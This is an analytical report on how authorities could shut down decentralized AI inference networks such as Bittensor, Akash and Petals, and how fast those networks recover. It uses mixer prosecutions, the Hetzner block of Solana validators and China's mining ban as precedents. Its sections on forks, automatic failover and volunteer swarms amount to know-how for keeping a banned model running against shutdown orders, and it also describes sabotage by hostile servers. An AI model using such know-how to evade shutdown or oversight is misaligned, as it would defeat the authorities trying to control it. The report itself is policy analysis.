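Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, who helped create Tornado Cash, two days after the US sanctioned it in August 2022. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. He left custody in February 2025, under electronic monitoring, to work on his appeal. American police arrested another founder, Roman Storm, in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion, which left prosecutors free to retry him on those charges.

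Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill founded Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin wallet with a mixing service. Police arrested them in April 2024 and seized the service's web servers. Both pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge in July 2025, and that November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years and Hill to four.

The two services fared very differently. Tornado Cash runs on programs that nobody has to maintain, and they kept working. Its use had already collapsed after the sanctions, so the effect of Pertsev's arrest is hard to isolate. Storm's case is more informative. By Bitquery's count, deposits more than doubled between the half-year before the trial and the half-year that included the conviction. The end of US sanctions in March 2025 probably explains much of that rise, but the verdict didn't drive users away.

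Samourai's mixing depended on a coordinator, a server that matched users, so mixing stopped when the authorities seized the servers. Anonymous developers calling themselves Ashigaru copied the open-source wallet and started a new coordinator in 2025. The arrests also frightened the company behind Wasabi Wallet, a competitor, into shutting down its own coordinator in June 2024, although nobody had charged it. Other people then began running coordinators for the same software.

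Chutes and io.net resemble Samourai because a company's servers connect customers to machines. Bittensor's ledger falls between Samourai and Tornado Cash. It would keep running if its developers were arrested, but it needs far more upkeep than Tornado Cash. Without patches, it might run for months without trouble or fail within a week, depending on its bugs.

Both American mixer prosecutions relied on a law against moving money without a license. A developer of inference software might never handle customers' money, in which case prosecutors would need a different charge, such as helping users commit a crime or breaking export controls. The mixer cases are therefore an uncertain guide to how courts would treat such a developer.

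### Proposed protection in US law

US policy has moved in developers' favor since those arrests. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, and that the department would stop bringing such licensing charges over truly decentralized software that never holds users' money. Congress hasn't written the change into law, so a later administration could reverse it.

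The Clarity Act, a broad bill on crypto markets, would go further. The Senate Banking Committee's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) summarizes a provision that would exempt "non-controlling" developers from the rules for money transmitters. Anyone who intentionally moved money for someone else, knowing it came from a crime, would still be criminally liable. The National Sheriffs' Association's *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (2026) objects that the exemption would cover mixers and similar services that hide transactions.

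The bill stalled on 15 September 2026, when the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to take it up, short of the 60 votes it needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it. It was still a proposal on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). According to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, a separate bill from February deals with the criminal statute under which Storm and the Samourai founders were charged.

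A law like the Clarity Act could gradually make administrative keys less useful as a point of leverage. For trading protocols, the bill's test is whether someone has control or discretion, or can alter or censor what the protocol does. Three people who can rewrite a ledger's rules overnight would have trouble showing that they lack control. Developers who wanted the exemption would have a reason to give up their keys, and a court could then no longer order them to use those keys.

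### Could the community fork?

Forking a network means copying its software and ledger and continuing without the people in charge. Supporters of these networks usually cite this option when others worry that developers or key holders might turn hostile or go to jail. The copying is easy, but a working network also needs several things that nobody can copy.

| What the fork needs | How it gets it |
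|---|---|
| Code | Copies it, if it is open source |
| Balances and registrations | Copies them from anyone with a full copy of the ledger |
| Ledger validators | Recruits them |
| Administrative keys | Chooses new holders, or removes the powers |
| Download sites | Sets up new ones that people will trust |
| Miners and scoring validators | Persuades them to connect to the new ledger |
| A token that people will buy | Finds exchanges and investors |
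| Customers | Persuades front ends to use the new ledger |

The token is likely to be the hardest part on Bittensor. Every holder of TAO would also own the same amount of the new token, but nothing guarantees it a price. If it sold for a tenth of TAO's price, the same emissions would pay for only about a tenth as many GPUs.

If Akash forked, each lease and deposit would exist on both ledgers, but both copies of a lease would depend on the same GPU. The GPU's owner would have to choose which ledger to honor, and a customer who had chosen the other would lose access to it.

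Past forks have taken anywhere from a few hours to several months:

| Fork | Cause | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, March 2013 | A software bug split the ledger in two | Several hours to reunite it |
| Steem to Hive, March 2020 | A buyer replaced the main block producers, with help from exchanges | 18 days |
| Ethereum, June to July 2016 | A thief drained an investment fund that ran on the ledger | 33 days |
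| Bittensor, May to November 2021 | The ledger's first version stopped because of consensus problems | About six months |

Hive is the closest precedent for a revolt against people who have taken control. The entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social media ledger, along with the company's large stake. Exchanges used their customers' tokens to help him vote out the block producers, who then launched Hive with a copy of everyone's balances except the company's. Ethereum's fork, by contrast, had the backing of its leading developers, but some people still rejected it and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic.

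None of those developers was hiding from the police. In a crackdown, the people best able to organize a fork might already be under arrest, which could deter others from trying. Forking is unattractive even without that danger. Covenant AI had a famous model, a grievance and plenty of attention, but it left Bittensor without trying to fork the network.

Permissionless entry would help a fork get its machines back, because miners and scoring validators could register on the new ledger without asking the foundation. But miners would earn no emissions until it launched. One who rents a GPU for $2 an hour would spend $864 over the 18 days that Hive took, or $1,584 over the 33 that Ethereum took. A front end with paying customers could cover those costs and keep its miners working. A subnet that relied on emissions alone would probably lose most of its machines before the new ledger was ready.

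## Operators of the machines

A fork, a new front end and a restarted ledger all need someone to run the GPUs. These operators are also the only people who can switch off the machine a model is running on. A company such as Chutes can stop forwarding its customers' requests, but the miner's machine stays on and could serve someone else.

To disrupt a network through its operators, an authority would have to find them, have legal power over them, and remove machines faster than others could take over their work. That would be fairly easy if a few dozen companies owned most of the GPUs, and very hard if thousands of hobbyists did. Akash seems closer to the first case. There is much less public information about Bittensor and io.net.

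### Who supplies the GPUs

Akash averaged 58 active providers in the first quarter of 2026, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the research firm Messari. The late-2025 GPU figures in this table are calculated from the percentage declines given in the article.

| Quarterly average | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
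|---|---|---|
| Active providers | 63 | 58 |
| GPUs offered | about 786 | 334 |
| GPUs in use | about 197 | 84 |

Around May, AMBCrypto (2026) reported 61 providers and only 217 available GPUs. The average of fewer than six GPUs per provider is a poor measure of concentration, because some providers offer only CPUs and one data center could own most of the GPUs. Nobody seems to have published the largest providers' shares.

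TokenPost describes Akash's suppliers as mostly data-center operators. Akash is trying to change that with Homenode, which opened for sign-ups in early 2026 and lets people rent out gaming and workstation cards from home. Javed argues that this makes the network harder to knock out, since machines in Seoul and Frankfurt would keep running if someone bombed a data center in the Gulf. This is true only for smaller models, because the cards Homenode first accepted have 24 to 48 gigabytes of memory each, far too little for the largest open-weight models. Home machines therefore couldn't replace a lost data center for customers who need those models. Home operators also register on an Akash website, whose records could help an investigator find them.

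Bittensor's miners can own their machines or rent them. According to a mining guide from OnFinality, miners who want to avoid buying hardware commonly rent from Amazon's and Google's clouds or from specialized GPU clouds. Hydra Host (2025), a broker that rents out servers from independent data centers, advertises that the biggest miners get their machines through it. In its example, one miner texted at 11 p.m. asking for a very large number of gaming GPUs in Europe and had a quote five minutes later. Hydra Host is promoting its own service, but its account is consistent with a Chutes brochure describing a subnet that draws on dozens of data centers and nearly 100 support teams.

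Miners' earnings give a rough idea of how concentrated mining is. Lui and Sun found that the top 1% of wallets on a typical subnet collected about 24% of the rewards. Among miners alone, the median subnet had a Gini coefficient of 0.50, on a scale from 0 (every wallet earns the same) to 1 (one wallet earns everything), and subnets ranged from 0.20 to 0.95. Concentration among operators is probably higher, because one operator can have many wallets.

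*Own Your Mind* reports that io.net has GPUs from more than 138 countries, but that count doesn't show how the GPUs are distributed. One country could have nine-tenths of them. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025), a study of the computers behind cryptocurrency networks, found that more than half of the active internet addresses in the networks it measured were in the United States and Germany, and over 80% were in nine countries. Most of those computers don't need GPUs, so inference networks may be distributed differently. If the distribution is similar, two governments could reach about half the machines.

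### What an Akash provider can do to a running job

An Akash provider can end a customer's job with one command. Akash Network's *Lease Management* explains that closing the bid ends the provider's side of the lease and frees the machine. The provider selects one of four reasons: an unstable workload or environment, planned decommissioning, a customer who never sent instructions, or no particular reason. None of the specific reasons covers a court order, so a provider obeying one would presumably select the last option.

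By default, the customer gets no warning and may lose data, according to Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*. The ledger's software pauses the job, and the customer has to reopen bidding to move it to another provider. But the provider can't close the customer's whole deployment or take back the deposit, according to an older Akash Network guide, so the customer still has money to lease another machine.

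Software can do this without the customer. At a hackathon in February, one team built AkashGuard, which checks a customer's services every 30 seconds. According to Javed, if it detects with high confidence that a service has failed, it closes the deployment, opens a new one and accepts a bid. With a tool like that and an available GPU elsewhere, a small model might be back within minutes. A large model would take longer because its weights take longer to download. DeepSeek V3's weights are roughly 700 gigabytes, which would take about three hours at the 500 megabits per second that Akash requires of audited providers.

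Customers can protect themselves with the notice period described earlier, but Akash Network's *Reclamation* says providers offer one only if they change a setting. Customers keep paying the full rate during that period. When the guide came out, Akash's standard command-line tool had no command for starting the notice period.

None of this would stop a provider from obeying an urgent court order, because it can simply unplug the machine.

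A provider can also act more selectively by blocking particular container images, which Akash Network's *Operations* lists as a routine task for providers. A court could order providers to block an image containing a banned model, though other images could contain the same model. Confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the machine's owner, would make such orders harder to carry out, as encrypted prompts would, and the provider might have to close the whole lease instead. Overclock Labs billed the community fund for nearly 590 hours of work on confidential computing in the second quarter of 2026.

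### What verification would add

Akash's planned trust levels would make operators easier to find. According to Akash Network, an operator would have to prove its identity with a business registration, a web domain or a digital credential to reach the lowest verified level. A domain wouldn't be enough for the next level, and the top level would require a registered business. Operators at the lowest verified level would only have to state their location. At higher levels, auditors would check it by measuring how long signals take to reach the machine.

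According to Akash Network, the current audit requires each provider to publish whether its machines are in a data center, an office or a home, and which hosting company it uses. An authority could use this information to find the hosting companies whose cooperation would affect the most providers.

The new levels would also require operators to answer reports of serious incidents within 72 hours at the lowest verified level and within one hour at the highest. These deadlines are meant to help customers, but they would also give a government a contact who answers quickly.

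The two highest levels require a provider to complete about 98% of its leases without ending them itself, so a provider with 200 leases in the period could close four. If a court ordered it to close ten, it could lose its level and many of its customers, unless the auditors made an exception. Well-rated providers therefore have a reason to fight orders that cover only some of their customers.

It isn't clear whether the levels are in force yet. Under the plan, they would first run alongside the current badge, without enforcement, for testing, and would become the main system three to six months later.

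### Hetzner and the Solana validators

An authority may not need to know who the operators are if it can order their hosting companies to act. In November 2022 one such company, Hetzner of Germany, blocked every Solana validator on its servers. These machines kept a ledger rather than running AI models, but their owners had joined an open network for token rewards, as Akash's providers and Bittensor's miners do.

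Three months earlier, the Solana Foundation's *Validator Health Report* (2022) had counted 1,915 block-producing validators and verified that at least 88% of them had independent owners. But many of those owners rented servers from the same company, Hetzner. Sam Padilla, a Google Cloud developer, estimated that Hetzner hosted about 40% of the validators, with 20% of the stake, according to ForkLog's *Hetzner blocks access to Solana node servers* (2022).

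Hetzner's terms prohibited crypto activity. The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access* reports that the company's share of Ethereum's hosted nodes fell only from about 16% to 12% after it publicly restated this ban in August. Blocking server access was far more effective, taking more than 1,000 Solana validators offline within hours.

| | Solana's validators |
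|---|---|
| August 2022 | Just over 1,900 |
| 2 November 2022 | More than 1,000 offline, with 20% to 22% of the stake |
| A few days later | Nearly all back, at other data centers |
| A few weeks later | Almost all the stake back |
| March 2023 | More than 2,400 |

The account of the recovery comes from the Solana Foundation (2023), which promotes the network, but other data broadly support it. ForkLog reported soon after the block that the share of stake assigned to offline validators had fallen to 3.39%. Some of that drop could have come from investors moving their stake to validators that were still running, as one of Solana's founders had urged.

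Solana never stopped, because less than a third of its stake was missing.

The recovery took days because the same owners rented servers elsewhere. Newcomers contributed little, since Solana had been gaining about 95 block-producing validators a month, and replacing 1,000 at that rate would have taken more than ten months. Suitable servers were easy to find and started at about $350 a month, according to a later estimate in Helius' *The Solana Foundation Delegation Program & the Challenges Facing Long-tail Validators*. Other companies also wanted the business. Horn (2022), in *Week in Review With Greg Osuri*, described Akash's efforts to attract displaced Solana operators. No law prevented the owners from running the same software at another data center the next day.

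Solana later lost far more validators without a sudden removal like Hetzner's. *Solana Observatory for Network Decentralization Analysis* (SONDA, 2026) found 783 active validators on 31 March 2026, about two-thirds fewer than in March 2023. SONDA doesn't give a reason, but costs seem a more likely explanation than bans.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's 2021 campaign against bitcoin miners is a better test of what a government can do. Miners' machines make enormous numbers of guesses in a race to add the next block. The total guesses per second, called the hash rate, shows roughly how much hardware is running.

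On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining. Over the next few weeks, provinces including Sichuan and Qinghai ordered mines to close, and a formal national ban followed in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of mining from data that groups of miners provide.

| Period | Hash rate (quintillion guesses per second) | China's estimated share |
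|---|---|---|
| April to mid-May 2021 | about 180 | 46% |
| Early July 2021 | about 85 to 90 | 0% |
| September 2021 | about 137 | 22% |
| December 2021 to January 2022 | about 180 or more | 21% |

The hash rate fell by about half in seven weeks and took another five or six months to recover. Much of the equipment went abroad. The United States' share of mining rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August, while Kazakhstan's more than doubled. Newly made machines also contributed to the recovery. The figure of zero for China's share in July is probably wrong, since a fifth of the world's mining could hardly have returned to China in two months. More likely, many miners had kept mining there in secret.

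The Chinese government removed about half of a worldwide network within two months, but it couldn't keep the network small or clear every machine from its own territory. In terms of the earlier replacement model, China forced machines out in one country, but newcomers could still join everywhere else.

Higher earnings helped the hash rate recover. As on Bittensor, the total payout doesn't shrink when miners leave, so the remaining machines each earned about twice as many coins. Bitcoin's price also more than doubled between its July low and November high, and the hash rate might have recovered more slowly if the price had stayed low.

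### Would GPUs come back as quickly?

Displaced GPUs would probably return to an inference network more slowly than bitcoin machines returned to mining, mainly because their owners have other options. A bitcoin machine can do almost nothing but mine, so when China banned mining, owners there had to ship their machines abroad, sell them or scrap them. An operator leaving Akash could rent out the same GPU on another platform without moving it.

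AI hardware is also harder to move than bitcoin machines. A typical bitcoin machine of 2021 weighed about 15 kilograms, used about 3 kilowatts and needed little more than power, cool air and a modest internet connection. A server with eight H100 GPUs weighs about 130 kilograms and can use 10 kilowatts. The newest systems need buildings with much more power and cooling. Activant Capital reports that most specialized GPU clouds use liquid-cooled racks that support over 100 kilowatts each. Even existing bitcoin mines may not be suitable. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* says Bitdeer, a mining company, seems to be planning to demolish its buildings and use the sites' power connections for new AI data centers. US export controls also limit where owners can send the best AI chips. None of these limits applies to a single gaming card, which one person can carry.

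An operator who rents doesn't need to move any hardware, just as Solana's validators didn't, but has to find another GPU to rent. That used to be easy. According to TAO Daily, Chutes could get machines with H200 GPUs for about $0.77 an hour through its payments to miners. By May 2026 these GPUs were scarce and expensive, and data centers commonly wanted longer commitments. A miner who lost a machine might have to sign a contract lasting months to get another, which is risky during a crackdown.

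### Spare machines

Idle GPUs already on a network can take over lost work much faster than newcomers can. Akash was using only 84 of its 334 GPUs in early 2026, or 25%. (TokenPost gives the utilization as 33.7%, which is roughly the number of GPUs in use divided by the number idle.) If police seized half the GPUs at random, about 42 busy ones would go offline, but the remaining half would include about 125 idle ones, enough to take over all the lost work if they were the right type.

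The police would have to remove 292 of the 334 GPUs (87%), leaving 42, to cut the work in half for longer than it takes customers to move. With fewer than 60 providers, that might still take a manageable number of court orders, especially if a few data centers own most of the GPUs. But the providers would have to be in countries that cooperated, and the orders would have to arrive at about the same time.

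Spare capacity is less useful to customers who need eight fast GPUs in one machine. If only three providers offered such machines and all three closed, dozens of idle gaming cards elsewhere could not replace them. A government worried about one very capable model could therefore focus on the few operators whose hardware can run it.

### Laws that reach small operators

A government can already use search warrants and seizure orders against an operator in its own country if it can tie the operator's machine to a crime. New rules for computing services would mostly make operators easier to find.

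In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities. The rule would cover any service that lets customers run software they choose, regardless of the provider's size, although small providers could use simpler procedures. Providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment, and make sure foreign resellers did the same. A separate part would require reports when foreigners trained certain large AI models, but running a finished model wouldn't count as training.

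The department doesn't appear to have issued a final version by late 2026. The identity checks are based on a 2021 executive order, and the reports on AI training are based on a 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

If the rule took effect, it would help investigators most with operators who rent. An American cloud company would have to know the identity of a foreign Bittensor miner using its GPUs, even if the miner's customers and the validators scoring its work knew only a wallet address. The rule would be harder to apply to Akash, where an American provider receives orders from wallets and normally never learns who owns them. The provider would need a way to check identities before accepting a lease. On io.net, the company could check identities on behalf of all providers.

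Another US proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the government apply export controls to people who use American chips over the internet from abroad. Those controls now mainly cover shipping the chips. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it doesn't seem to have become law.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services of every size, including those outside the EU that serve customers there. A hosting company that receives a valid order to act against specific illegal content has to tell the authority what it did. Small firms are exempt from some of the act's other duties, but not from this one. An Akash provider could well count as a hosting service. However, the act doesn't make any AI model illegal, so a court would need to base its order on another law.

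Small operators may give in without a court order. Akash's leases brought in $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026, according to TokenPost, or an average of about $4,400 for each of the 58 providers. A few hours with a lawyer could cost that much, so many operators would probably close a lease or leave the network after a single official letter. People thinking of joining would have good reason to rent out their GPUs elsewhere.

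## Volunteer swarms that pay nobody

Volunteers earn nothing, so they have even less reason than small Akash providers to fight a court order. But an authority has fewer ways to put pressure on a volunteer network. Petals has no token for exchanges to delist, no ledger to halt, no scores that set anyone's pay and no administrative keys. Its operators also have no pay to cut off, which rules out one of the four effects a shutdown can have.

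### How Petals answers a request

A language model is a stack of layers that process text one after another. BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, has 70 main layers and takes up about 352 gigabytes, far more than a gaming GPU can hold. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes how volunteers can run it together. Each server loads as many consecutive layers as its GPU has room for. If every GPU had 8 gigabytes of memory, the model would need 44 servers, or 22 if they stored its parameters less precisely.

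The user's program, called a client, then does the following:

1. It contacts one of a few machines whose addresses come with the software. These first-contact machines introduce it to the swarm.
2. It looks up who holds which layers in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants store jointly.
3. It measures the delay to nearby servers and picks the fastest chain that covers every layer.
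4. It converts the prompt into numbers on the user's own computer and sends them through the chain.
5. It uses the result to choose the next text token, then repeats the trip for the one after that.

Servers select their own work. A new server reads the directory and takes the layers with the least capacity, and servers periodically check whether switching layers would make the whole swarm faster. On io.net, the company's platform assigns the work.

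### When a server drops out in the middle of an answer

Each server keeps intermediate results for the text so far, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new text token. Those results are lost if the server goes offline, so the client saves everything it has sent to each server. When one fails, the client finds one or more servers with the same layers and resends the saved inputs. The replacements rebuild the lost results, and the answer continues from where it stopped.

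Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, tested this on a smaller BLOOM model split across four GPUs. They made transfers between the GPUs fail at random and measured how many tokens per second each method produced in a run of 1,024 tokens.

| Chance that a transfer fails | Restart the answer after a failure | Recompute everything at each step | Petals' method |
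|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1 in 100 | Not finished in an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

A run of this length needs about 4,000 transfers. If one in 1,000 fails, the chance of finishing without a failure is only about 2%, so restarting wastes nearly all the work. The test used four GPUs in one computer, so it shows that the recovery method works but not how long recovery takes over the internet. If the method works equally well there, answers in progress would survive a raid on one server, as long as another server held the same layers.

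### How fast it ran

The two papers also measured Petals' speed under different network conditions. These figures are for sequences of 128 text tokens.

| Model and machines | Network | Text tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, three servers with one A100 each | 1 Gbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| The same | 100 Mbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| The same | 100 Mbit/s, delay of 100 ms | 1.23 |
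| BLOOM, 12 smaller virtual servers | 100 Mbit/s, delay of 100 ms | 0.57 |
| BLOOM, 14 real servers in Europe and North America | Ordinary internet | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), three servers with one T4 each | 1 Gbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| The same | 100 Mbit/s, delay of 100 ms | 1.57 |

Delay matters more than bandwidth because each step sends only a few kilobytes, but that data has to pass through the whole chain. The alternative for someone with one GPU was "offloading", which keeps the model in ordinary memory and loads it onto the GPU piece by piece. Its theoretical maximum speed with BLOOM was 0.18 tokens per second.

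The 14 real servers belonged to individuals and university labs, and four were behind firewalls. At their speed, an answer of 200 text tokens would take about four minutes. Petals later advertised up to six tokens per second for Llama 2, which would cut that to about 33 seconds. Willison (2023), an outsider, tried the public swarm with BLOOM and reported in *2nd January 2023* that it "worked exactly as advertised".

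### Two departures can stop a model

A chain has to include every layer, so whether the model runs depends on the layers held by the fewest servers. Suppose a 70-layer model runs on 29 identical servers that can each hold seven layers. A full chain needs ten servers, one for each seven-layer segment. Nine segments have three servers each, and the tenth has two.

If those two leave, the remaining 27 servers have room for 189 layers, but nobody can get an answer from the model. When Petals is short of servers, it shows users an error message with a request to connect a GPU.

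The model stays down until another server loads the missing segment. Seven layers of BLOOM come to about 35 gigabytes, which would take about 47 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, the minimum the 2022 paper recommends for servers, or under five minutes at 1 gigabit per second. To stop the model for longer, an authority would have to remove 20 of the 29 servers, leaving fewer than ten.

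Ordinary absences can have the same effect as a raid. If each server is offline 10% of the time, independently of the others, both holders of the weak segment are offline together 1% of the time, and all three holders of any other given segment 0.1% of the time. Without rebalancing, the model would be unavailable for about 27 minutes a day, more than half of it because of the weak segment. Lin and Zhang warn in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) that real failures are correlated, which makes such estimates too optimistic. For example, volunteers in one time zone might all switch off their computers at night.

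Borzunov and colleagues tested rebalancing in 2023 with 206 simulated servers that came and went in a daily cycle. Between 100 and 110 were online at the busiest times and 15 to 25 at the quietest. When servers picked their layers at random, the swarm usually couldn't form a complete chain. When only newcomers chose carefully, the swarm worked while servers were joining but quickly slowed as they left. Full rebalancing kept the model available throughout, mostly within 10–15% of the best possible speed. That is impressive, because 15 such servers would hold only about 83 layers on average, and the model needs 70. But the simulation used no GPUs, so it is weak evidence of how quickly real servers can load new layers.

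### Petals in 2026

Development of Petals appears to have stopped. As of October 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a record of the project's public code, shows the last change in September 2024. The latest release is about three years old. Two people made 427 of the 513 recorded changes (83%), so the project depended heavily on them.

The state of the public swarm is less clear. *SwarmHarness* (2026), a paper proposing another decentralized network, says Petals had over 800 active servers at its peak, but gives no date. There doesn't seem to be a published count for 2026. The project's package page still includes a call for people to connect their GPUs, but the models it offers, such as Llama 2, Falcon and BLOOM, date from 2022 and 2023.

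Researchers still use the Petals code. *Serving Chain-structured Jobs with Large Memory Footprints* (2026) tests new ways of forming chains in a modified version of Petals. The experiment ran on three GPUs in one machine, divided to imitate nine servers, so it isn't evidence that the public swarm is still running.

### AI Horde's central server

AI Horde, which generates images as well as text, also runs on volunteers' GPUs, but a central server coordinates them. According to AI Horde, the server checks each request, splits it into jobs and queues them. Volunteers' machines, called workers, poll the server for jobs. They never accept incoming connections for jobs, so an outsider can't find them the way a Petals client finds servers.

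Each completed job earns its worker "kudos", points that have no cash value but help users get larger requests accepted. According to AI Horde's *Kudos*, workers also earn a small amount just for being online. Both Petals papers proposed a similar scheme, in which volunteers would earn points to spend on faster service.

Closing AI Horde's server would stop new jobs immediately, however many volunteers stayed online. The effect would be much like closing io.net's platform, but AI Horde would be easier to replace because its server software is public. AI Horde says that an organization can install a private copy within hours. The front page of AI Power Grid, a separate service, reuses much of AI Horde's text, which suggests that others have already built on the project. A replacement would still have to persuade volunteers to connect to it, and users could lose their kudos.

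AI Horde also depends on unpaid programmers. In *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update*, a May 2023 post, lead developer dbzer0 described recent events as "fairly disruptive". The project had lost the volunteers who maintained one of its main components, and the remaining developers had to focus on fixing the problem.

### Levers that remain without a token

Blocking the first-contact machines would keep out new servers and any client that relied on the built-in addresses. Servers already in the swarm could still find one another through the shared directory. Petals has had a milder version of this problem. An old list in its code includes numeric addresses marked as temporary "until DNS issues get resolved" (DNS translates website names into addresses). The project also moved from petals.ml to petals.dev. Volunteers could likewise move to a new domain after a seizure, or start a separate swarm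 with their own first-contact machines.

A new server uses the monitoring website to check whether others can reach it. According to Petals, the server still starts if the site is down. Closing the site would therefore achieve little. Someone who took it over could do more damage by keeping it online and reporting every new server as unreachable. Once volunteers worked out what was wrong, they could switch off the check.

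Under the project's instructions, volunteers install Petals directly from GitHub. Removing the code from GitHub would mainly hinder newcomers, as with Bittensor's and Akash's software. The license lets anyone republish the code, and GitHub users have made 651 copies, though GitHub could remove those too.

*The model's weights.* Volunteers who want to host Llama 2 have to request access from Meta, its developer, and from Hugging Face, the site that distributes it. When Falcon 180B came out, Petals offered it only through its own chatbot while it waited for the developer to clarify the license. Cutting off downloads would leave existing servers working but could prevent rebalancing. In the earlier example, the 27 remaining servers might not have copies of the seven missing layers. If they couldn't download those layers, two departures could stop the model until someone with a full copy shared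 it.

The shared directory that lets clients find servers would also help an investigator find the volunteers who run them. Volunteers get almost nothing in return for the legal risk. The package page offers to thank people who host ten or more layers by displaying their names. Volunteers also pay for their own electricity, which would cost about $20 a month for a 350-watt GPU at full power, at the price Lin and Zhang assume.

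Open entry creates another lever, because anyone can join the swarm, including a hostile government that wants to sabotage it. Lin and Zhang's argument that unpaid volunteers have no motive to cheat doesn't apply to such a government. Its servers could return wrong answers, a risk both Petals papers acknowledge. They could also claim to hold layers that few other servers hold, so that honest servers would load different ones, and then refuse to answer. Clients drop servers that fail, but the government could keep adding new ones. A server holding the first layers can also reconstruct users' prompts, which would help police gather evidence.

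Petals' proposed defenses against bad servers would bring back some of the points of leverage it avoids. The 2023 paper suggests having a few "validator peers" check servers, ban bad ones and award points. A court could then order those validators to ban honest servers.

### Is a swarm harder to stop than a paid network?

A volunteer swarm is harder to stop through financial pressure or legal action against companies than a token-paid network. A fall in a token's price can't drive out volunteers, and Petals' design puts no company between clients and servers. Even a brief interruption is hard to cause if several servers hold each layer of the model. But these strengths only help while people keep contributing. Petals declined without anyone attacking it, and no government appears to have tried to shut it down.

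Under the replacement model from earlier, a swarm that loses 2% of its servers each day needs 16 new ones a day to keep 800 online. In October 2026, people and automated systems were downloading Petals' main package about ten times a day. If one download in ten led to a new server, the swarm would settle at 50 servers. The 2% and one-in-ten rates are only illustrative, and the download count leaves out people who install from GitHub.

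The lack of rewards may not be the main reason for Petals' decline. Its developers stopped updating it, and users may have preferred newer models that fit on one GPU. Volunteer projects can also grow very large. *SwarmHarness* reports that BOINC, which mostly runs scientific calculations, has used more than 5 million volunteers' computers. Payment doesn't guarantee growth either, since the number of GPUs at both Chutes and Akash has fallen. But payment gives GPU owners a reason to contribute even if they don't care about the project, and Petals never offered them one.

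Volunteers can also move to new software. Mesh LLM, a free program, lets people pool their GPUs in a public network with one command. It splits a model among several machines only if the model doesn't fit on one, so a small model could survive as long as one server remained. If a model loses its last server, idle machines detect this within about a minute and can start running it. But newcomers still need a directory to find Mesh LLM's public networks. The program's background version also has a setting to turn off self-updates, which suggests that it updates itself by default. If so, whoever controlled the updates could disable many volunteers' machines at once.
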